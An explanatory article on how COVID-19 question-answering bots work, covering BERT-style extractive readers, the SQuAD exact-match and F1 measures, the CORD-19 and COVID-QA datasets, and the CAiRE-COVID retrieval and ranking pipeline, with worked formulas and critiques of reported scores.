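# COVID-19 question-answering bots: how they are built and how their answers are checked

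## How a reading-comprehension model finds an answer in a text

A COVID-19 question-answering bot takes a question about the disease in ordinary language, such as "How long is the incubation period?", and returns an answer instead of a list of documents. Researchers and companies began building these bots in the first months of the pandemic, when several hundred new papers on COVID-19 came out every day and no doctor could keep up with them. By June 2020, dozens of search and question-answering tools ran on one collection of coronavirus papers, as Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues reported in *CORD-19* (2020).

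Some bots copy a passage from a scientific paper, while others match the question to an answer that people wrote or approved in advance. General-purpose chatbots, which now answer most questions of this kind, run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and compose an answer word by word. Builders of all these programs report test scores that are often good, but members of the public can't judge from a good score alone whether to rely on an answer. The explanation starts with how the copying programs work.

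Copying an answer from a text is called extractive question answering. The program receives a question and a text and returns one continuous stretch of that text, called a span. This approach is attractive in medicine because every answer is a quotation from a paper, and the program cannot invent sentences. It can still quote the wrong sentence, or cut the right one off in a misleading place.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

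Most of the models that do this copying descend from BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages. The first stage, pre-training, used no questions. The researchers took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, blanked out most of those, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. They also had it judge whether one passage followed another in the source. After this training, BERT turns each token of a text into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version) that depends on both the token and the words around it.

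The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. For question answering, the usual examples come from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to ask up to five questions about each paragraph they were shown and to highlight the span of text that answered each question. The web page blocked copying and pasting so that workers would use their own words. The dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs, drawn from 536 Wikipedia articles on subjects ranging from pop musicians to abstract concepts.

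Fine-tuning takes little computation, which partly explains how small teams could put a COVID-19 bot online within weeks. Devlin and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on a single Cloud TPU, a specialised Google processor, to turn a pre-trained BERT into a strong SQuAD model.

A year later, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) built RoBERTa by keeping BERT's architecture and changing the training. They trained it for longer, in bigger batches, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16, and dropped the task of judging whether one passage followed another. They concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". COVID-19 projects used both models, which find answer spans in the same way.

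### Scoring every possible span

The program joins the question and the passage into one sequence and feeds it to the model, which produces a vector $T_i$ for the token at position $i$. Fine-tuning adds only two new vectors to BERT, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. Multiplying $S$ and $T_i$ number by number and adding up the products gives the token's start score, $S \cdot T_i$. The end score, $E \cdot T_i$, comes about in the same way. During training, a formula converts the start scores into probabilities that add up to one over the passage:

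$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S \cdot T_k}}$$

A matching formula covers the end scores, and training adjusts the model to make the correct start and the correct end more probable. To answer a new question, the program gives each span from position $i$ to position $j$ the score

$$s_{i,j} = S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j, \qquad j \geq i$$

and returns the span with the highest sum. The condition $j \geq i$ only rules out answers that end before they begin.

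Suppose the question is "How long can the incubation period last?" and the passage is "The incubation period averaged 5 days and rarely exceeded 14 days." The scores in the table below are invented, and any token not listed has start and end scores below zero.

| Position | Token | Start score | End score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | averaged | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | days | 0.8 | 5.6 |
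| 9 | exceeded | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 14 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 11 | days | 1.1 | 5.2 |

The highest-scoring start is "14" and the highest-scoring end is the first "days", for a sum of 11.6, but this pair is invalid because the end comes before the start. The program prints "14 days", which has the highest score among valid spans (6.0 + 5.2 = 11.2). "5 days" scores 9.7, and the longer span from "5" to the last "days" scores 9.3.

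That is a fair answer, but it leaves out "rarely exceeded" from the original sentence. Those words allow for patients who fell ill later, which might matter to someone counting the days after contact with a sick relative. The scores also measure only how well a span fits the question, not whether the sentence is true, so a false sentence in a bad paper can fit perfectly.

The fit depends on context from both directions. Whether "14" begins an answer, for example, depends a good deal on the word after it. Devlin and colleagues tested this by training a version of BERT that could use only the words to the left of each token. It scored 77.8 on SQuAD, while an otherwise identical model that could use the words on both sides scored 87.9.

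### Exact match and F1

Those figures are F1 scores. F1 is one of two measures that Rajpurkar and colleagues set up for SQuAD, and nearly all later work on extractive bots has kept both. Each measure compares the model's answer with a gold answer, the one a human annotator marked as correct, and ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match is all or nothing. With $N$ questions, a model answer $p_n$ to question $n$, and a set $G_n$ of gold answers from different annotators,

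$$\text{EM} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,p_n \in G_n\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the model's answer is identical to any of the gold answers and 0 if not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats each answer as a bag of tokens, without regard to order, and combines two fractions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in the model's answer}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in the gold answer}}$$

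$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When a question has several gold answers, only the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions, usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose the gold answer to a question about whether a remedy works is "does not prevent infection", and the model returns "prevent infection". Both of the model's tokens occur in the gold answer, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The model found two of the gold answer's four tokens, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, even though the model's answer means the opposite of what the paper reported.

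Rajpurkar and colleagues give an example of a harmless mismatch, in which one annotator marked "movement of the monsoon trough" and another just "monsoon trough". If "the" is ignored and the longer version is treated as the gold answer, the shorter one has precision 1, recall 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 can therefore give the same score to an answer that is harmlessly shortened and to one that reverses a medical fact. Exact match doesn't separate them either, because it gives both zero. This hardly matters for an encyclopedia, where most disagreements are harmless, but in medical text "not", "rarely" or "in mice" can greatly change what an answer means.

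The same measures need careful interpretation when a model appears to beat people. The best version of BERT, a combination of several models, reached an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, compared with 91.2 for humans. But the human score came from comparing one crowdworker's answer with those of the others, and most mismatches were about how many words to include. A model with 87,599 training examples has many chances to learn where annotators tend to start and end their answers, which is a real but rather narrow skill.

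### Questions that the text does not answer

The first SQuAD had a more basic weakness as training for a public service, because every paragraph contained the answer to its question. A model could score well by picking the span that looked most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it as an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 to address this, combining the old questions with 53,775 new ones that cannot be answered from their paragraphs.

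They asked crowdworkers to make these hard to spot. Each new question had to concern the paragraph's subject, and the paragraph had to contain something of the right type to serve as a tempting wrong answer. One paragraph, for instance, mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. When the authors inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions in their development set, the trick was a swapped name, number or date in 21%, an antonym in 20%, and an added or removed negation in 9%. (Another 7% turned out to be answerable after all.)

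A BERT model can decline such questions with almost no new machinery. The program places a special marker at the very start of the input, and that marker has a vector too, $C$. Devlin and colleagues let "no answer" count as a span that starts and ends at the marker, with the score $s_{\text{null}} = S \cdot C + E \cdot C$. The program then returns a real span only if

$$\max_{j \geq i} s_{i,j} > s_{\text{null}} + \tau$$

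where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Put the question "How long can the incubation period of SARS last?" to the sentence about 5 and 14 days, in a paper on COVID-19. Say the best span is still "14 days", now with 9.9, the no-answer score is 9.4 and $\tau$ is 1. The span would need more than 10.4, so the program abstains. Liu and colleagues took another route with RoBERTa and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for whether a question has an answer, alongside the span scores.

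The strongest model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 85.8 on the old dataset but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. A program that refused every question would score 48.9, because just under half of the test questions have no answer and a correct refusal earns full marks. When the models did answer an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the tempting wrong answer about half the time. Later that year, BERT raised the score on SQuAD 2.0 to 83.1.

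The threshold $\tau$ determines how often a bot declines to answer. Devlin and colleagues set it to whatever value gave the highest F1 on a sample of SQuAD questions. Under the scoring rules, a model loses one mark for either a needless refusal or a confident answer to a question the text leaves open. That is reasonable for Wikipedia trivia, but a parent asking about a child's drug dose would presumably prefer ten refusals to one wrong number, and a developer could raise $\tau$ for such questions. How much that helps depends on whether high scores go with correct answers, a property called calibration. Calibration matters a great deal when a voice assistant reads out a single answer.

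### Searching first, then reading

In the description so far, the model is given the right paragraph, but a person asking about COVID-19 supplies only a question. Running BERT over every paragraph of a large collection for each question would take far too long, so answer bots split the work. A retriever uses a fast search that takes little computation to find passages likely to hold the answer. A reader, the reading-comprehension model described above, then picks the answer span from those passages.

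*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes DrQA, a well-known system of this type. Its reader predates BERT, but later bots kept the same design. The retriever ranks about five million Wikipedia articles by the words and word pairs they share with the question, giving more weight to rarer terms, and passes on the top five. The reader then scores spans in every paragraph of those articles and returns the best one overall. Converting the scores to probabilities within each paragraph would make them add up to one, so a span could get a high probability even in a paragraph about something else. DrQA therefore compares the scores before this conversion, which keeps paragraphs on a common scale.

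The reading model is less accurate when the right paragraph has to be found first. Given that paragraph, it matched the gold answer exactly on 69.5% of SQuAD questions. The figure fell to 49.4% when it was given only the right article, and to 27.1% when the search covered all of Wikipedia.

It is unclear how much the retriever and the reader each contributed to the drop. *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) attributes it largely to the retriever. Chen and colleagues thought their retriever worked fairly well, since the text of the answer occurred somewhere in the five articles for 77.8% of questions. A rough calculation partly supports them. If the reader had kept its 49.4% score on those questions, the whole system would have scored about 38%, but it scored 27.1%. Some of the missing 11 points must come from the reader choosing spans in the wrong articles,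 though the 77.8% overstates how often the retriever found a useful article, because it counts any article that contains the answer string. The reader had also lost 20 points before the retriever was involved, when it was given a whole article and chose another sentence on the same topic. Chen and colleagues add that SQuAD's questions are partly at fault, because workers wrote them while looking at a paragraph and many are ambiguous without it.

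A reading-comprehension model's SQuAD score measures how well one component of a COVID-19 bot works under favourable conditions. The user sees only a single answer and, when that answer is wrong, cannot tell which component failed.

### CORD-19

CORD-19, the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset, took Wikipedia's place as the collection in 2020. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released it on 16 March 2020 at the request of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Microsoft, the National Library of Medicine and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative contributed papers or tools, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coordinated the work. The launch statement, CSET's *Call to Action to the Tech Community*, described the first version as containing over 29,000 articles, more than 13,000 with full text, and asked AI researchers for tools that could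 help answer urgent scientific questions about the disease.

By mid-June 2020, CORD-19 had more than 140,000 papers, about half of them with full text. The release of 22 March 2021, used in *Understanding progress in software citation*, had 490,904 entries. The final version, released on 2 June 2022, had 1,121,433 entries, according to *Machine Learning–Based Approach for Identifying Research Gaps*. Only around 370,000 of its papers came with full text, according to *Content Aware Analysis of Scholarly Networks* (2024), so for most entries a bot could search only the abstract, if there was one.

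The collection's contents affect the answers more than its size does. Lo and colleagues gathered papers from medical databases, the World Health Organization and preprint servers, where scientists post work before peer review. They accepted any paper whose title, abstract or body mentioned a coronavirus, including the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. In June 2020, papers and preprints from that year made up nearly 40% of the collection, so most of what the first bots searched was older than COVID-19. A sentence about the incubation period of SARS can fit a question about "the coronavirus" as well as any other sentence, and a span score doesn't reflect a paper's year or whether it was peer reviewed unless a developer adds that information.

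Lo and colleagues also left out technical reports and government publications, where official advice on masks or isolation would have been, and they noted a shortage of Chinese-language papers from the first weeks of the epidemic. Much of a medical paper's evidence is in its tables, but the team attached tables to only about a quarter of the full texts. In the notes that accompany the files, the Allen Institute for AI (2020) warned that it had cleaned the text well enough for text mining but not for people to read papers from it directly, yet an extractive bot shows people pieces of that text.

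The call to action ran as a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. More than 500 teams entered the first round with programs that pulled answers out of the papers. The medical experts who looked at the entries found summary tables of articles the most useful, and the second round called for those instead. That preference makes sense because early studies of a new disease disagree. A table lets a doctor compare ten estimates of the incubation period, while an extracted span gives only one. Lo and colleagues wrote that the extracted answers "need expert vetting".

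A model trained on SQuAD was poorly suited to these papers. It had learned from encyclopedia paragraphs that state a fact once, in plain prose, but now had to pick spans out of clinical writing full of hedges, abbreviations and conflicting estimates. Researchers use the term "domain shift" for such a difference between the text a model is trained on and the text it is used on. The direct remedy is to fine-tune the model again on questions about the new kind of text. For COVID-19, biomedical experts had to write those questions, as they did for the COVID-QA dataset in 2020.

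## COVID-QA: training a model on questions written by biomedical experts

COVID-QA consists of 2,019 questions about 147 scientific articles from CORD-19, each paired with an answer marked in the article's text. Möller, Reina and colleagues published the questions in *COVID-QA* (2020) with a reader they had trained on them, and anyone could download both. Möller worked at deepset, a Berlin company that makes question-answering software. Reina, a medical doctor, worked at Intel.

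Fifteen volunteers, all with at least a master's degree in biomedical sciences, wrote the questions. Reina vetted their credentials and then checked every question and answer by hand. Relying on experts and manual checks keeps a dataset small. SQuAD, which crowdworkers wrote, has more than 50 times as many questions.

### Questions written to fit an answer

The volunteers marked a stretch of an article as an answer and wrote a question to go with it. Every question therefore has an answer in its article, and the question often borrows the answer's wording. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, displays a sample in which one question is "What is the main cause of HIV-1 infection in children?" The marked answer names mother-to-child transmission and then repeats most of the question word for word, so a reader could find it by matching words. (The article is a genetics study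 of HIV from 2009. CORD-19 took in any paper that mentioned a coronavirus.)

A worried member of the public asks something more like "Can I still visit my mum if I have a cough?" That person hasn't read the article and doesn't know its vocabulary, and the collection may not contain the answer. Some of the experts' questions make sense only to someone with the article open. *Efficient Machine Reading Comprehension for Health Care Applications* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one that reads "Which 4 studies were included?"

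This is only partly a criticism, because the dataset's Hugging Face page lists the intended users as researchers, health authorities and frontline workers. But a high score on COVID-QA would mostly show that a model can find a passage that an expert has already found.

### What the extra training achieved

Möller and colleagues began with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SQuAD. On the COVID-QA questions, it scored 21.84 for exact match and 49.43 for F1. They then trained it further on the experts' questions.

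A large separate test set would have left too few questions for training, so the researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the questions into five parts of about 400 each, trained a model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with a new model each time until every part had been the test set once. The five models averaged 25.90 for exact match and 59.53 for F1.

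F1 rose by ten points and exact match by only four, so the training evidently improved the model's overlap with the right answers more than its choice of exact boundaries. Answers average 3.2 words in SQuAD and 13.9 in COVID-QA, so a model trained only on SQuAD probably returns spans that are too short. Learning to return longer spans would raise F1 even if the model learned nothing about medicine. Möller and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from this.

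Scores also varied widely within the dataset. *roberta-base-squad2 for QA on COVID-19*, a model card by Chan, Möller and colleagues, gives separate scores for the five parts of an earlier version of the data, from 23 April 2020. (A model card is a short description that developers publish alongside a model.) F1 ranged from 46.1 to 59.9, with an average of 49.9. That spread is larger than the whole gain from training that the COVID-QA paper reports. The model that deepset released came from the part with the highest score, so its 59.9 probably overstates how well it would do on new articles.

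### Cutting a long article into windows

Even the best of these scores is far below what similar models achieve on Wikipedia articles. deepset's RoBERTa model has an F1 of 84.0 on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *deepset-roberta-base-squad2*. Möller and colleagues suspected that scores were lower on COVID-QA because its questions were more complex, its documents were much longer, and each question had only one marked answer, which made the scoring harsh.

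The difference in length is certainly large. An average COVID-QA article has 6,118.5 tokens, compared with 153.2 for a SQuAD paragraph. No BERT-type reader of the usual kind can take in a whole article, so the program cuts it into overlapping windows. Chan and colleagues set the window length to 384 tokens and the stride, which is the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next, to 128. For an article of $N$ tokens, a window length $L$ and a stride $s$, the number of windows is

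$$n = 1 + \left\lceil \frac{N - L}{s} \right\rceil = 1 + \left\lceil \frac{6118.5 - 384}{128} \right\rceil = 46$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The question takes up some of the 384 places, but the count stays at about 46.

Neighbouring windows share roughly two-thirds of their text, so an answer cut off at the edge of one window will appear whole in another. The reader scores the spans in each window separately, and the program compares the best ones. A correct answer therefore has to outscore the highest-scoring wrong answer from more than 40 other windows, whereas a SQuAD paragraph usually fits in a single window.

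### The suppressed "no answer" option

Only two or three of the 46 windows contain the whole answer. In the documentation for its training software, deepset explains that the software treats every window without the answer as an example of a question with no answer. If the COVID-QA reader was trained this way, its training data contained well over ten "no answer" examples for each example with an answer, which would strongly bias it towards giving no answer.

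The model card contains a setting that counteracts this, `no_ans_boost = -100`. According to deepset, the program adds this number to the score for "no answer", so a negative value makes that result less likely. The setting serves as the threshold $\tau$ in the rule for declining. In the earlier example about SARS, $\tau = -100$ would lower the score that a span has to exceed from 10.4 to −90.6. The confidence scores that Nguyen and colleagues report for this reader range from 0.84 to 11.81, so a shift of 100 almost rules out "no answer".

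The −100 setting makes sense for the test because every COVID-QA question has an answer in its article, so declining to answer can only lose marks. In public use, the retriever will sometimes supply an article unrelated to the question, and a reader model with this setting will quote from it anyway. A developer who loads the released model into deepset's software gets a default of 0 instead of −100. But the software also leaves "no answer" out of its results unless the developer turns it on, and its minimum confidence threshold is off by default, so it can still quote an irrelevant article, a problem the COVID-QA scores don't measure.

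### Testing the explanation about length

If long articles were the main difficulty, scores should rise sharply when the reader gets only the right paragraph. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on about 500 of the questions, using the released COVID-QA reader and another built on BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text.

| Text given to the reader | F1, COVID-QA reader | F1, BioBERT reader |
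|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 72.4 | 54.0 |
| Six paragraphs chosen by a retriever | 72.4 | 59.1 |
| Sentences chosen by the authors' method | 74.4 | 59.7 |
| The paragraph known to hold the answer | 75.7 | 64.4 |

Their own method estimates how useful each sentence is. They removed a sentence from the text, ran the reader again, and recorded how far the reader's F1 or confidence fell. They then trained a model to predict that fall for new questions, and kept the sentences with the largest predicted falls, along with their neighbours. This made the whole system six to seven times faster, which was a bigger practical benefit than the two extra points of F1.

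Removing nearly all of the irrelevant text raised the COVID-QA reader's score by only 3.3 points, which probably understates the effect of text length. Nguyen and colleagues drew their test questions at random from the full dataset, and the released reader had already trained on four-fifths of an earlier version of it. It may well have memorized many of the answers, which would also explain why it scored 72.4 in their test and 59.5 in the original paper. The BioBERT reader gained 10.4 points when given only the right paragraph but still reached just 64.4, so length accounts for at most part of the shortfall.

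The study also found that the COVID-QA reader could lose a correct answer when given less text. Asked which method is useful for delivering small molecules to the whole body, it correctly answered "intranasal" when it had the full article. It returned "no answer" when it had only the relevant passage, which begins with the words "intranasal entry". Adding one more sentence about intranasal delivery restored the answer. For a question about research on severe pandemics, adding an irrelevant sentence about MERS also restored the answer. Nguyen and colleagues counted 21 questions on which their shorter text made the answer much worse, and their method had chosen the text badly in only four of them. A model can thus answer correctly for reasons that no person would accept, and its score does not show when this happens.

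### One marked answer per question

The scoring itself seems to explain much of the rest. Another question in Hugging Face's sample asks how many children HIV-1 infected worldwide in 2008–2009. The marked 18-token answer starts with "more than 400,000" and goes on to say how most of the children caught the virus and where they lived. If a model returned only "more than 400,000", most people would call the answer perfect, but it would score zero on exact match and 0.29 on F1, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/18.

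SQuAD reduces this problem by accepting any of several gold answers. COVID-QA has only one per question, so the reader's score depends on matching how much text one volunteer chose to highlight. The single answer also prevents calculating a human score the way SQuAD does. Möller and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves the dataset's difficulty unclear. An F1 of 60 could be 30 points below an expert's score or fairly close to it.

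### Later readers on the same questions

In *TOP-Training*, Sengupta, Heaton and colleagues (2023) tested many question-answering models on COVID-QA with five-fold cross-validation. The models in this selection were trained on SQuAD and then on COVID-QA, except for the last, an LLM with no extra training.

| Reader | Main source of its earlier training text | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with TOP-Training | General text plus 47,000 machine-written articles | 41.5 | 69.1 |
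| PubMedBERT | Biomedical papers | 39.9 | 68.5 |
| LUKE | Wikipedia | 41.0 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa | General text | 38.9 | 67.4 |
| Longformer | General text | 37.8 | 66.6 |
| BioBERT | Biomedical papers | 37.6 | 65.7 |
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 33.6 | 60.0 |
| MedAlpaca | Medical instructions | 0.03 | 5.2 |

The top entry is the authors' own method. They collected technical terms from the dataset, had a language model write a mock research article about each one, and trained RoBERTa on those articles before the usual fine-tuning. They did not check whether the articles were true. The method scored 1.7 F1 points higher than ordinary RoBERTa, and training on Wikipedia pages about the same terms instead gave about half that gain.

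LUKE, which was trained on Wikipedia, did as well as PubMedBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers. Extra training on CORD-19 lowered the F1 of another scientific model, SciBERT, from 65.6 to 63.6. Medical vocabulary therefore can't be the main obstacle. Longformer, which can process much longer text than RoBERTa, did slightly worse, which is further evidence that text length isn't the problem.

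The RoBERTa score deserves some caution. Möller and colleagues trained the same type of model on the same questions, yet this F1 is eight points higher than theirs. The reason is unclear, but one difference is that Sengupta and colleagues started from readers trained on the original SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions. The eight-point difference between the two set-ups is almost as large as the largest gap between any two readers from BERT upwards in the table.

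Cross-validation can also inflate scores. Each article has about 14 questions, so a random split puts questions about the same article in both the training and test sets. Sengupta and colleagues ran an extra trial with no shared articles, using 1,676 questions for training and 343 for testing, and the scores were lower. This trial is more relevant to a bot that has to answer questions about papers published after its training.

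### CoQUAD and COVIDRead

By 2022, COVID-QA's articles were two years old and had nothing on vaccines in use or long COVID. In *CoQUAD*, Raza, Schwartz and Rosella (2022) built a complete bot that covered these subjects. They gathered nearly 18,000 papers from CORD-19 and LitCovid, a collection of COVID-19 articles from the medical database PubMed, leaving out preprints and anything published before 2020. Public health experts wrote 150 question-answer pairs for the bot.

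Raza and colleagues report an exact match of 77.5% and an F1 of 77.1% when a correct answer anywhere in the bot's top 20 counts. These scores are far above any on COVID-QA, but for the top answer alone, exact match was 53.9% and F1 was 50.4%. The retriever put a relevant document first only about half the time. Raza and colleagues also fine-tuned and evaluated the reader on the same 150 pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how well the bot would answer new questions.

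An answer that matches exactly also has an F1 of 1, so under the standard definitions average F1 can't be lower than exact match. In CoQUAD's results it is lower for the first and last entries in the list, which means at least one of the measures is not the standard one. Raza and colleagues also tested the COVID-QA model and report an exact match of 67.5%, while the COVID-QA paper reports 25.9%. CoQUAD's abstract gives a figure of 77.5%, which a reader might take to mean that the bot is right three times out of four.

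Saikh, Sahoo and colleagues (2021) aimed for a large dataset in *COVIDRead*. They used a grammar-analysis program to pick out noun phrases from 42,359 CORD-19 abstracts. Each phrase became an answer, and another program wrote a question to fit it. This produced more than 100,000 question-answer pairs. Three annotators with biomedical training checked some of them, but the paper gives two figures for how many, 18,000 and 40,000.

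The authors inspected 1,000 questions and found that 35% were clear and grammatical, 40% had small faults, and 25% were incomplete or unintelligible. One question asks for the name of the human coronavirus, and its supposed answer is a fragment that runs from "Wuhan" to a count of cases.

Saikh and colleagues then tested several readers on 1,000 hand-written pairs. A BioBERT reader trained on about 39,000 checked questions had an F1 of 34.4. Training on the full set of more than 100,000 gave 34.0, so adding the unchecked questions did not help. The best result, 37.2, came after further training on the hand-written set, which was also the source of the test. Saikh and colleagues list these scores next to COVID-QA's 59.53, but the tests differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

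### Large language models and the limits of the test

Sengupta and colleagues also ran three LLMs on COVID-QA, and all three scored close to zero for exact match. They concluded that such models are poorly suited to extractive questions. The result is very weak evidence about current LLMs, because the models were small (the largest had 13 billion parameters), had no training on the task, and received each article in chunks, most of which didn't contain the answer. Exact match also gives no credit for a correct answer in an LLM's own words.

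Stronger LLMs do far better on similar tests. *FoQA* (2025), which tests models on answers copied from Faroese texts, reports an F1 of 77.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 36.0 for the best BERT-type reader. The smaller readers struggle with Faroese because they were trained on little of it. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best of 14 LLMs correctly answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions about patients' records. LLMs can evidently find facts in medical text, but neither result can be converted into a COVID-QA score.

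No one appears to have published a current LLM's score on COVID-QA. Such a score would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been on the open web since 2020 and may be in the models' training data. COVID-QA is still useful for detecting a reader that fails outright, such as XLNet, which had an F1 of 8.6 in the trials by Sengupta and colleagues. But it is a poor guide to which of two competent models is better, since most of the trained readers score between 60 and 69 and nobody knows what an expert would score.

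Newer tests have moved away from matching spans. *EpiQAL* (2026) has LLMs choose among listed options in questions about epidemiology, so the length of an answer no longer affects the score. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) measures how well 13 LLMs extract answers and, separately, how often they give an answer when the report contains none. The correlation between the models' SQuAD-style F1 and their rate of false answers was −0.59 in one comparison and a statistically non-significant +0.25 in another. A high F1 therefore did not reliably indicate that a model would decline to answer when it should.

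## CAiRE-COVID: from a typed question to a highlighted answer

A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology put CAiRE-COVID online in 2020. The system added a search step to the kind of reader that COVID-QA tests. It searched the CORD-19 papers for relevant paragraphs, highlighted the sentences that seemed to answer the question, and added a short summary. *CAiRE-COVID* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the formulas and settings, so we can follow one question through the whole system.

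The system won one of the ten tasks in the Kaggle contest on CORD-19. The tasks were long, compound questions, and one was about the range of incubation periods and how it varied with age and health. The team split this one into three short questions, and credits such splitting with helping in the contest. Unlike the winning version, the public website did not split questions, because the automatic methods the team tried had not improved the results enough.

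### Finding paragraphs with BM25

Suppose a visitor types "What is the incubation period of COVID-19?" CAiRE-COVID begins with a keyword search. Its index holds each paragraph of each full text as a separate item, along with the article's title and abstract, and a formula called BM25 ranks these items against the question. Search engines have used BM25 since the 1990s because it is fast and needs no training. For a question $q$ and a paragraph $d$, a common version is

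$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_{t,d}\,(k+1)}{f_{t,d} + k\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The logarithm gives each word $t$ of the question a weight, which is higher for rarer words. $N$ is the number of paragraphs in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million paragraphs, a word found in 1,000 of them has a weight of 6.9, and one found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. "Incubation" will therefore count for much more than "COVID-19".

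The fraction depends on how often the word occurs in the paragraph, $f_{t,d}$, and on the paragraph's length $|d|$ compared with the average length $L$. The developer chooses $k$ and $b$, which Lu, Wang and Li (2021) set to 1.5 and 0.75 for a similar system in *Revealing Opinions for COVID-19 Questions Using a Context Retriever, Opinion Aggregator*. With those values, a word that occurs once in a paragraph of average length contributes 1.0 times its weight. Two occurrences contribute 1.4 times the weight, ten contribute 2.2, and the contribution never exceeds 2.5. A single occurrence in a paragraph of twice the average length contributes only 0.7. The formula therefore keeps a paragraph from ranking first just because it is long or repeats one word.

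BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A paragraph that reports the "days from exposure to first symptoms" answers the visitor's question but will rank low because it doesn't contain "incubation" or "period". The usual remedy is a neural retriever, which converts questions and passages into vectors and looks for passages whose vectors are close to the question's. Levy, Mo and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Domain Question-Answering for COVID-19 and Other Emergent Domains*, trained one on COVID-QA and compared it with BM25. They counted a search as successful if a retrieved passage had a sentence close enough to the gold answer or to the question.

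| Search method | Success in top 5 passages | Success in top 50 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Neural retriever | 30.0% | 55.6% |
| BM25 | 34.6% | 55.6% |
| Neural retriever, then BM25 | 36.2% | 60.7% |

BM25 did at least as well as the trained model, so it was a sensible choice for a team in a hurry. But even the combined search failed on about two in five questions with 50 passages to choose from.

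### Two readers and one confidence score

CAiRE-COVID passes the retrieved paragraphs to two models, each of which picks an answer span. One is BioBERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD. The other is an earlier model from the same group, built on the language model XLNet. The group had trained it on six question-answering datasets, drawn from Wikipedia, news articles, trivia and questions typed into Google, hoping the variety would help it handle unfamiliar text. It did fairly well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions it had not trained on, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 66.6 for a large BERT model trained the same way. Su and colleagues chose not to train it further on COVID-19 questions because they wanted to keep this general ability.

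If the two readers select the same span, or one span lies inside the other, the program merges them. Otherwise it keeps both. It then shows the visitor the whole sentence containing each span, so any qualifier in that sentence, such as "rarely exceeded", stays visible.

Each reader also attaches a score to its answer. With $s_m$ for the XLNet reader and $s_b$ for BioBERT, the combined confidence is

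$$s_{\text{conf}} = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\min(|s_m|,|s_b|) - \max(|s_m|,|s_b|) & \text{if } s_m < 0 \text{ and } s_b < 0 \\ s_m + s_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Scores of 8 and 7 give a confidence of 15. Su and colleagues call the scores prediction probabilities, but a probability can't be negative, so the numbers are presumably raw scores of some kind.

Oddly, the rule for two negative scores can lower an answer's combined confidence when one reader's score rises. If both readers give −6, the combined confidence is 3 − 6 = −3. If the XLNet reader's score then rises to −2, the combined confidence falls to 1 − 6 = −5. Su and colleagues give no reason for the rule, and no good one is obvious.

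### Ranking the paragraphs again

The program now puts the paragraphs in a new order, which decides what the visitor sees first. It picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives of the question as keywords and computes a second keyword score for each paragraph:

$$s_{\text{match}} = \lambda_1\, s_{\text{freq}} \cdot \sigma(l - l_c) + \lambda_2\, s_{\text{num}}$$

Here $s_{\text{freq}}$ is how many times the keywords occur in total, $s_{\text{num}}$ is how many different keywords occur, and $l$ is the paragraph's length. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ reduces the credit for short paragraphs. The published settings are $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, $\lambda_2 = 10$ and $l_c = 50$. With these, $\sigma$ is almost a switch, since it is below 0.01 at a length of 45 and above 0.99 at a length of 55. The final ranking score adds half of the readers' confidence:

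$$\text{score} = s_{\text{match}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{conf}}$$

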